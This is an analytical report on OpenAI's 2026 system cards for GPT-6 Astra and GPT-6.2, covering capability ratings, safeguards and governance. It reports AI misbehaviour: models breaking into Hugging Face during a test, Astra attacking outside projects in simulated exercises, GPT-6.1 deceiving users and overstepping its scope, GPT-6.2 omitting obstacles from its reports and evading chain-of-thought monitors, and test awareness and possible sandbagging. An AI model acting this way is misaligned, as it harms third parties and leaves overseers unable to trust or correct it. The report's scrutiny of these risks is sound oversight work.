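A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack on them.

OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which it had used to identify High models, because its models now scored too well on them. These are some of the results it reported instead:

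| Test | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks based on 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | 81.7% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| OpenAI's fresh version of ExploitBench, with 20 recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SRE-Bench: analyzing programs without their source code, four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
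| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 10 solved | 1 solved (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench does not show that it can discover flaws, because the test gives a model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra may have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to use the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it recalled.

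To avoid this problem, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5%. The drop from 100% does not show how much contamination had inflated the first score, because OpenAI seems to have scored the tests differently. ExploitBench combines a model's progress over five attempts and gives partial credit. On the new test, 31.5% of 20 flaws is 6.3, so the score is probably an average over repeated attempts. Astra still scored almost six times as high as GPT-6 Sol. During the test it also found two unreported flaws, which OpenAI wrote that it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

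The most direct evidence comes from two tests on real products. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system. Up to 64 copies of the model could work in parallel. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to try the public release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In the operating system, Astra took 12 hours to find unknown flaws and use one of them to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names. This is sensible while the flaws may remain unpatched, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well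 protected the targets were.

### Irregular's results and the wording of the threshold

Irregular, the security firm that had tested earlier models, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and attacking flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

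On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every challenge on that test seven months earlier. In a separate set of exercises on avoiding detection, Astra had a success rate of 52%.

| Condition for Critical | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests; Irregular's finds in several kinds of product | Success against more than two hardened targets, or any success against one in Irregular's tests |
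| Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Nine of ten scenarios on CyScenarioBench | A complete attack on a hardened network |

OpenAI did not state which condition it thought Astra met. Its summary describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which is close to the first condition. But the card describes only two expert-led tests on hardened products, too few to support "many".

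The results from OpenAI and Irregular do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort setting with web access, while Irregular's sandboxes had no public internet, and the two may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI did not discuss the difference in the card. The rating therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

Even so, the rating was right. A model that can defeat a current browser in less than two days can probably do the same to other products, and waiting for proof across many systems would mean leaving the safeguards off until then. The rating also took up OpenAI's time and computing power, so the company had little reason to exaggerate. Later results from the UK AI Security Institute support the rating.

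OpenAI was more definite here than in its first High ratings, which were precautionary. It wrote that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

### How 63% became 90% in biology

For biology, OpenAI returned to its precautionary wording. In its summary of the ratings, it states that Astra "reaches" High, but in the detailed assessment it says it is treating the model as High and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

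The assessment draws on four written tests. OpenAI published an indicative threshold for each test, which it had not done for o3 in 2025, and gave two scores per test. One of these, the refusal-adjusted score, counts every refusal as a correct answer, including replies that deliberately leave out the dangerous part.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
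| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changed the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra's unadjusted score of 63.33% equals 38 correct answers, ten short of the threshold of 48. Its adjusted score of 90% equals 54 correct answers, which implies that Astra declined to answer 16 questions and got the other six wrong.

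$$\frac{38}{60}=63.33\% \qquad\qquad \frac{38+16}{60}=90\%$$

The adjusted figure is an upper bound, since it assumes that Astra would have correctly answered all 16 questions it declined. Ten correct answers among those would have been enough to reach 80%. SecureBio, which tested the model separately, excludes refusals from the calculation. By that method, Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on assuming that Astra would have answered every declined question correctly, unless those questions were much harder than the rest.

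The method is flawed because a model that refuses every question scores 100%. OpenAI noted that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and that the large jumps in adjusted scores came mostly from its safety training. As models refuse more, the adjusted score becomes a worse measure of what they know. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would be more informative. OpenAI used such versions for its tests of the Critical threshold but did not report their scores on these four tests.

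With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models, and it may retire them. In SecureBio's own testing, Astra got the best scores yet on two virology tests but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other knowledge tests.

### New tests for the Critical threshold in biology

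OpenAI assumed that inventing and designing something new would be among the main obstacles to reaching Critical in biology, so it tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments in biological design. It kept one earlier test and added three, all based on unpublished data. None of the tests requires a model to design a weapon.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Provisional threshold | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
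|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package (kept from earlier cards) | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

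Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and on the last test it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. For two of the tests, the table uses the score of a version without refusals because that score was closer to the threshold.

These results are reassuring about Astra, since it was far from most of the thresholds and had hardly improved on its predecessor. The thresholds are less certain. OpenAI said the three new ones were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods.

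The two tests OpenAI was retiring both had weaknesses. In one, a model had to identify which of five proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some training versions of Astra worked out from a label left in the test's settings that only one did. Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI did not explain the result. The other test graded designs by another computer model's predictions, so a high score might only have meant that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

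### AI self-improvement

OpenAI based its below-High rating in this category on five kinds of task, including improving the training of a small language model and writing efficient code for the company's own chips. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the training task. The most realistic test used 41 bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of them.

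OpenAI wrote that this result was below its indicative threshold for High but did not publish the threshold, which must be above 78%. An appendix that OpenAI added in September describes the same result as below the Critical threshold, which makes the record less clear. Like o3's tests, these measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps OpenAI's researchers.

### Safeguards against attackers

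OpenAI designed the cybersecurity safeguards to guard against malicious users and against harmful actions by Astra that nobody asked for. For malicious users, it considered three disasters in particular: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial plants, and a break-in to the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences.

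The protections are similar to those on earlier High models, but OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. Without the other protections, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests disguised with jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had created the prompts by attacking earlier models. To make the test fairer, it took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

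The two-stage monitor and account bans then have to stop what the model lets through. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it writes, and makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts the company considers risky.

OpenAI tested these layers together on a larger scale than before. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The search found new jailbreaks that helped develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that made the model break the rules while leaving it capable enough to be useful. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex with known universal jailbreaks that it planned to fix later.

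The strict refusals also block legitimate security work. OpenAI therefore offers vetted defenders a less restricted version through a program called Daybreak Blue.

| Defensive task | Astra's standard version | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building a demonstration attack to confirm a flaw | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorized simulated attacks | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

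These figures show that protection against misuse depends heavily on the vetting. Someone who steals a trusted user's account gets most of the abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI named this risk in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. The program began with a small group of testers. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader hacking test, though many of them were outside the program's purpose.

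### Safeguards against the model's own actions

Models caused the Hugging Face breach while trying hard to complete a test, with no malicious user involved. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards of this kind for internal use because it lacked long-range autonomy. For Astra, OpenAI accepted that the framework required them, citing the model's hacking skills and its "ability to act autonomously".

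OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra, isolates them more strictly, and monitors every internal use in which the model has tools. A new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also runs a monitor on the public version that can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra may do damage before the monitor reacts. For some requests from outside developers, the monitor can only send an alert.

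OpenAI treats monitoring as a second line of defense. It mainly argues that Astra is better aligned, meaning more likely to stay within the limits people set for it.

| Test of behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a ban by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
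| Caused harm in simulated office work, without extra instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built the test in the first row from the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the honeypot and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

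The UK AI Security Institute got a more worrying result in a similar test, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra acted maliciously against software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The tests were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, but the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behavior. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake. But 12% is a high rate for a scenario so close to what had happened in July, and it shows that the honeypot score of zero does not carry over to every similar case.

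Astra's awareness of tests also makes its good results less reliable. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehavior in its tests as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warned that if Astra deliberately underperformed on tests, this might go undetected.

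Critics of the launch accepted the Critical rating and agreed that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday work, but they objected to OpenAI's conclusion that it was better aligned. They argued that a sudden fall in misbehavior to zero, in a test where a model would certainly be caught, could mean either that the model respects the rules or that it has learned when breaking them won't help it. They would have found a moderate fall more reassuring. Others replied that the critics' view was impossible to test if they treated both high and low rates of misbehavior as bad news.

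That reply is somewhat persuasive, but the critics did describe a result that would have reassured them, and their concern is similar to Apollo's. OpenAI partly conceded the point on September 9, when it added to the card that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI's safety argument relies first on alignment and second on monitoring. But the company found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which makes it harder to confirm that Astra behaves as well in use as it did in tests. OpenAI wrote that it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit.

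### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI was clearer about who decided that the safeguards were sufficient than it had been in the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, which mentioned only the SAG's finding. It wrote that the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the protections were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The framework divides the roles in the same way.

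The sentence omits what the SAG recommended, whether Leadership followed the advice, and when either acted. It also covers only the safeguards. In describing the Critical rating itself, OpenAI wrote "we determined" and did not mention the SAG.

### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the GPT-6 family and covered them in an appendix to Astra's card. OpenAI treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology, and rated them below High in self-improvement. They have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, not the stronger set that OpenAI built for Astra.

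The gap in hacking ability supports the lower rating for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the 20 recent flaws, Sol scored at most 5.5% and Luna solved none. OpenAI wrote that the SAG "determined it had sufficient evidence to recommend" that both models were below Critical.

In biology, GPT-6 Sol also met none of the four provisional thresholds for Critical. OpenAI did not run the Critical tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High.

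## GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and the High rating in AI self-improvement

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Seven weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, a rating it had not given any earlier public model.

### The launch OpenAI stopped

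OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

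Those two faults are worse together. The user can undo the damage if a model oversteps but reports it honestly, but may never find out if the model also misreports its actions, especially when the product is meant to need less supervision.

Neither fault belongs to a tracked category, so no rating could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra on these grounds alone. The tests could still have mattered to a review of its safeguards, because OpenAI had based its case for releasing GPT-6 Astra mainly on the model's alignment. That case would have been hard to make again for a successor that was less honest and less likely to stay within its limits.

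It is unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reasoned this way, because no recommendation from the group on GPT-6.1 Astra appears to be public. Under the framework, OpenAI promises public reports on major deployments, which don't include cancelled launches.

OpenAI had been more tolerant in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models anyway because the absolute rates were low. Either GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or OpenAI had raised its standard after its models broke into Hugging Face that month. Jain's description of the results isn't enough to tell which.

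The cancellation did not cover GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI published that model's card, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on October 26. The addendum's alignment tests include the honeypot exercise from the GPT-6 Astra card and a test of whether the model deceives users.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't be making it. The objection holds even if OpenAI was right about this model. Jain referred to a bar, but outsiders can't see it, so they can't tell whether the next model clears it or whether the company has lowered it.

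### The ratings for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, the day of the launch. These are its ratings beside those from September:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Critical | High | High |
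| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |

The change in Sol's cybersecurity rating may affect more people than the new self-improvement rating, which got the attention. Eight weeks after rating the previous Sol below Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI was selling a new Sol rated Critical. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work".

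OpenAI had not given GPT-6 Sol the stronger safeguards it built for GPT-6 Astra, but it wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI said the stricter cybersecurity safeguards might interfere with legitimate users' vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

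Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the passage that gives the ratings. The passage begins "Based on the assessment below, we determined" and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor OpenAI Leadership. OpenAI had used the same "we determined" wording for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating.

### Crossing the self-improvement threshold

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold in AI self-improvement, meaning it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cybersecurity had been precautions. In self-improvement, the company went straight from "below High" in September to finding in November that a model met the threshold. Mowshowitz gave the company "kudos" for admitting this.

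The earlier results suggest that the step to High need not have been large. GPT-6 Astra's score on bugs from OpenAI's own research was equivalent to fixing 32 of 41, which was below the unpublished indicative threshold for High. Fixing one more would have raised the score to 80.5%. If OpenAI kept the same test and threshold, the next model had to fix between one and nine more bugs to pass. With so few bugs left, the test can show that a model has passed the threshold but not how far its ability exceeds it.

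The distance matters because the next level is Critical, which a model can reach by greatly speeding up the development of its successors. The ability to fix bugs is weak evidence that a model could do that. A measure of general capability over time would be more useful, and Mowshowitz lists one, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, among the card's topics. The name suggests a version of the index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Faster growth in scores on such an index could be an early sign that AI was speeding up AI research, although extra computing power or better data could have the same effect.

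Unlike GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of High in self-improvement, which fits its role as the cheaper model for routine work. The difference had few consequences under the framework. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security against theft of the model, which both models already needed because of their ratings in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's claim of a first also covers only models it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached High earlier. The capability matters most inside the company, because the threshold describes the work of OpenAI's own researchers.

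### Safeguards for a risk inside the company

Most of OpenAI's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, such as refusals and account bans, are designed to stop malicious customers. They do little about self-improvement, because a researcher who asks the model to speed up a training run is doing legitimate work that the model is meant to help with.

In its framework, OpenAI describes the danger in this category as "new challenges for human control of AI systems". If a model writes much of the code that trains its successor, staff may have less time to check each change, and a misaligned model could introduce a flaw that the successor inherits. Someone who stole the model could also use it to speed up their own AI research without oversight.

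OpenAI responded by tightening controls on its own use of the models. The card describes a stronger "internal safety and security posture" against malicious people and unauthorized behavior by a misaligned model. Separate sections cover the threat model for self-improvement, security controls and distillation. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation, in which another developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This could pass on some of the stronger model's research ability without theft of the weights.

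A day after the launch, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI summed up its approach to internal use as testing alignment and closely monitoring behavior. Both are sensible, and both go beyond what the framework requires for this rating. But the card's own highlights, as Mowshowitz lists them, include several results that make the two methods less reliable:

- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested.
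- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.
- Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out when reporting on their work.

OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its actions, yet it then released two models that were worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. The regressions may have differed greatly in size, and GPT-6.2 had no general decline in alignment comparable to GPT-6.1's. Even so, leaving out obstacles is a particularly serious fault in a research assistant. An engineer who hears that an experiment worked, but not that the model skipped a failing step, may build the next experiment on a false result.

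Mowshowitz published the most detailed criticism of the launch. He called OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most". He also thought OpenAI had no plan to reverse the decline in chain-of-thought monitoring, and he expected such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases where it was needed. He conceded that, for now, monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

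He argues that matching GPT-6 Astra's alignment scores means losing ground, because newer models face harder challenges and tests of them become more misleading. That goes slightly further than the evidence, since equal scores don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is less aligned. But they are weaker evidence of alignment than the same scores were in September, because a model that recognizes tests more often has more opportunity to behave well only while being tested.

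The complaint about monitoring is harder to answer. OpenAI had already reported in September that monitoring was less effective with GPT-6 Astra, and had promised to keep any further decline within an unspecified limit. Two months later, monitoring had become less effective again in some tests of the model that OpenAI considered most useful for building its next model.

### SecureBio and the missing refusals

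SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that had tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra, found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. It tested several versions of the model with different protections and published its findings in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

In one of its tests, an agent is asked to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models refused every request in this test, even without the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse them all.

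| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with the full public safeguards | 100% |
| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio wrote that this reduced the direct risk, but that a user might be able to apply the same method to a dangerous sequence.

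The public would not have seen this behavior in ordinary use, because the classifiers blocked every request in the versions with full safeguards. But a jailbreak can get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main protection.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. So outside testing could change the product before its release, unlike with GPT-4o. But the repair was fast, and the evidence that it worked comes from the same test that exposed the fault, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse requests of a different form.

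SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability. Excluding refused questions, the early version scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra; the expert baseline is 21.6%. The early version improved modestly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. Without biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

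OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. Mowshowitz reports that they were slightly lower on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. He doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology but wasn't confident, partly because he worried about sandbagging.

OpenAI also added exploratory tests that bear on the Critical threshold (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, tests the model's estimates of how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new computational methods, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In a third test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its results.

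The first two tests concern the kind of invention an expert would need to create a new threat. The third is closer to the other way a model can reach Critical, which is to complete the whole production cycle without a human. All three are indirect measures, and 21 results are too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

### Zero Energy and the Critical rating in cybersecurity

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its published evidence did not include a complete attack on a hardened network. On December 1, the UK government's AI Security Institute came close to providing evidence of one, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

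The institute had built a series of increasingly difficult networks since April, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. That month Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small, weakly defended company. Test networks usually contain a route that the designers put there for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy does not. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers worked through likely threats and had the security design reviewed, so a model has to find a way in that nobody planned.

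The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack by a member of the public:

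- The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the intruder.
- A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The rating concerns what a model can do without safeguards, so their absence doesn't weaken the case for it. The other two conditions matter more, because defenders might have noticed an intruder during five hours of activity, and the head start means the runs don't show a break-in under exactly the conditions the institute intended.

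Even with those reservations, this is good evidence for a Critical rating, because the two Astra models got through a network built to resist them on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its result. The result came three months after OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra, but it supports the choice not to wait for more proof.

It provides less evidence about GPT-6.2 Sol, which the institute did not include in the test. The Critical rating for that model, the cheaper and more widely useful of the two new ones, is still based mainly on OpenAI's own assessment.

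*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

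## Who decided, on what grounds, and what the documents leave out

Under both versions of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, OpenAI Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The system cards show only part of this process. For each of thirteen launches, the table lists the number of days from public release to the card's publication and the verbs OpenAI used to describe the SAG's role.

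| Launch | Days to card | Who rated the model | Verb for the SAG | Leadership mentioned? | Reasons, advice or limits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | SAG | Recommended, reviewed | No | Persuasion was "borderline" |
| o3-mini | 0 | SAG | Recommended, determines | No | Caution, as the reason for equal scores |
| Deep research | 22 or 23 | SAG | Classified | No | Warning that High in biology was near |
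| GPT-4.5 | 0 | SAG | Classified | No | Weaker than earlier models on most tests |
| o3 and o4-mini | 0 | SAG | Determined | No | Reasons for each category |
| ChatGPT agent | 0 | "We", following the SAG | Recommended, found | No | Reasons for caution, remaining risks |
| gpt-oss | 0 | SAG | Reviewed, concluded | No | Replies to outside reviewers, in a separate paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0 | SAG | Concluded, recommended | Only as receiving advice | Four further pieces of advice |
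| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0 | SAG and Leadership | Determined | Yes, in the rating | Too little consistency for High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | OpenAI | Found (safeguards) | No | The tests behind the rating, remaining risks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | "We" | Recommended (safeguards) | Yes, on the safeguards | Remaining risks |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 0 | SAG | Determined, recommended | No | Scores behind the lower rating |
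| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0 | "We" | None | No | Some worse results on honesty and monitoring |

OpenAI has improved most on timing. It published every card in the table on launch day, except those for GPT-4o and deep research. Readers can now examine the safety argument before they start using a model, though not in time to object to its release.

The launch documents are less consistent in the verbs they use for the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) role. "Classified" implied more authority than the 2023 rules gave the SAG, while "determined" fits the 2025 framework. Executives shared in the rating of GPT-5.2-Codex. The framework allows this, since it leaves all final decisions to Leadership, but it weakens a useful separation in which the SAG is supposed to judge how dangerous a model is before executives decide whether to sell it.

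OpenAI wrote only "we determined" for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and for the GPT-6.2 ratings. These are the most serious ratings it has published, and readers can't tell from that wording who made them. Some of the variation in wording is probably accidental, since OpenAI reuses text from older cards, but it could easily use one accurate sentence every time.

None of the passages the table is based on names the person who approved a launch or records a disagreement. Under the framework, the approver is Sam Altman unless he delegated the decision.

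OpenAI keeps fuller records internally. In the 2025 framework, it promised to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes another internal record, a written justification for accepting a model's risks. It includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions would be especially useful to outsiders because the cards list remaining risks but seldom specify what would make OpenAI restrict or withdraw a model.

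### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the SAG's members, whom it has described as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one year and may reappoint them. The company expects the role of chair to rotate.

Sandhini Agarwal is the only publicly known chair of the Safety Advisory Group. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, she had worked at OpenAI for five years when she took over in early 2025. A one-year term would have ended in early 2026, around the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is not publicly known whether she stayed on or who led the group when it reviewed GPT-6 Astra.

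The chief executive controls the membership of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews his launches. A member who often objected might not get a second term. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't detect it without knowing who had served. In his review of the 2023 framework, thezvi suggested adding some members from outside the company. The 2025 framework lets the SAG ask independent experts for an opinion. This is weaker because the SAG chooses when to ask and the experts have no vote.

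A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". OpenAI later promised to give employees summaries on request, which may have helped.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The SAG depends on the people who prepare its evidence, a job OpenAI's 2023 framework gave to the Preparedness team. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dent (2026) also covered the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

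"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this reply on August 18.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that specialists each cover one subject, but they differ on whether those specialists still make up a team. The change had begun by April 2025, when OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. But in May 2026 OpenAI still listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson mentions no one with that title.

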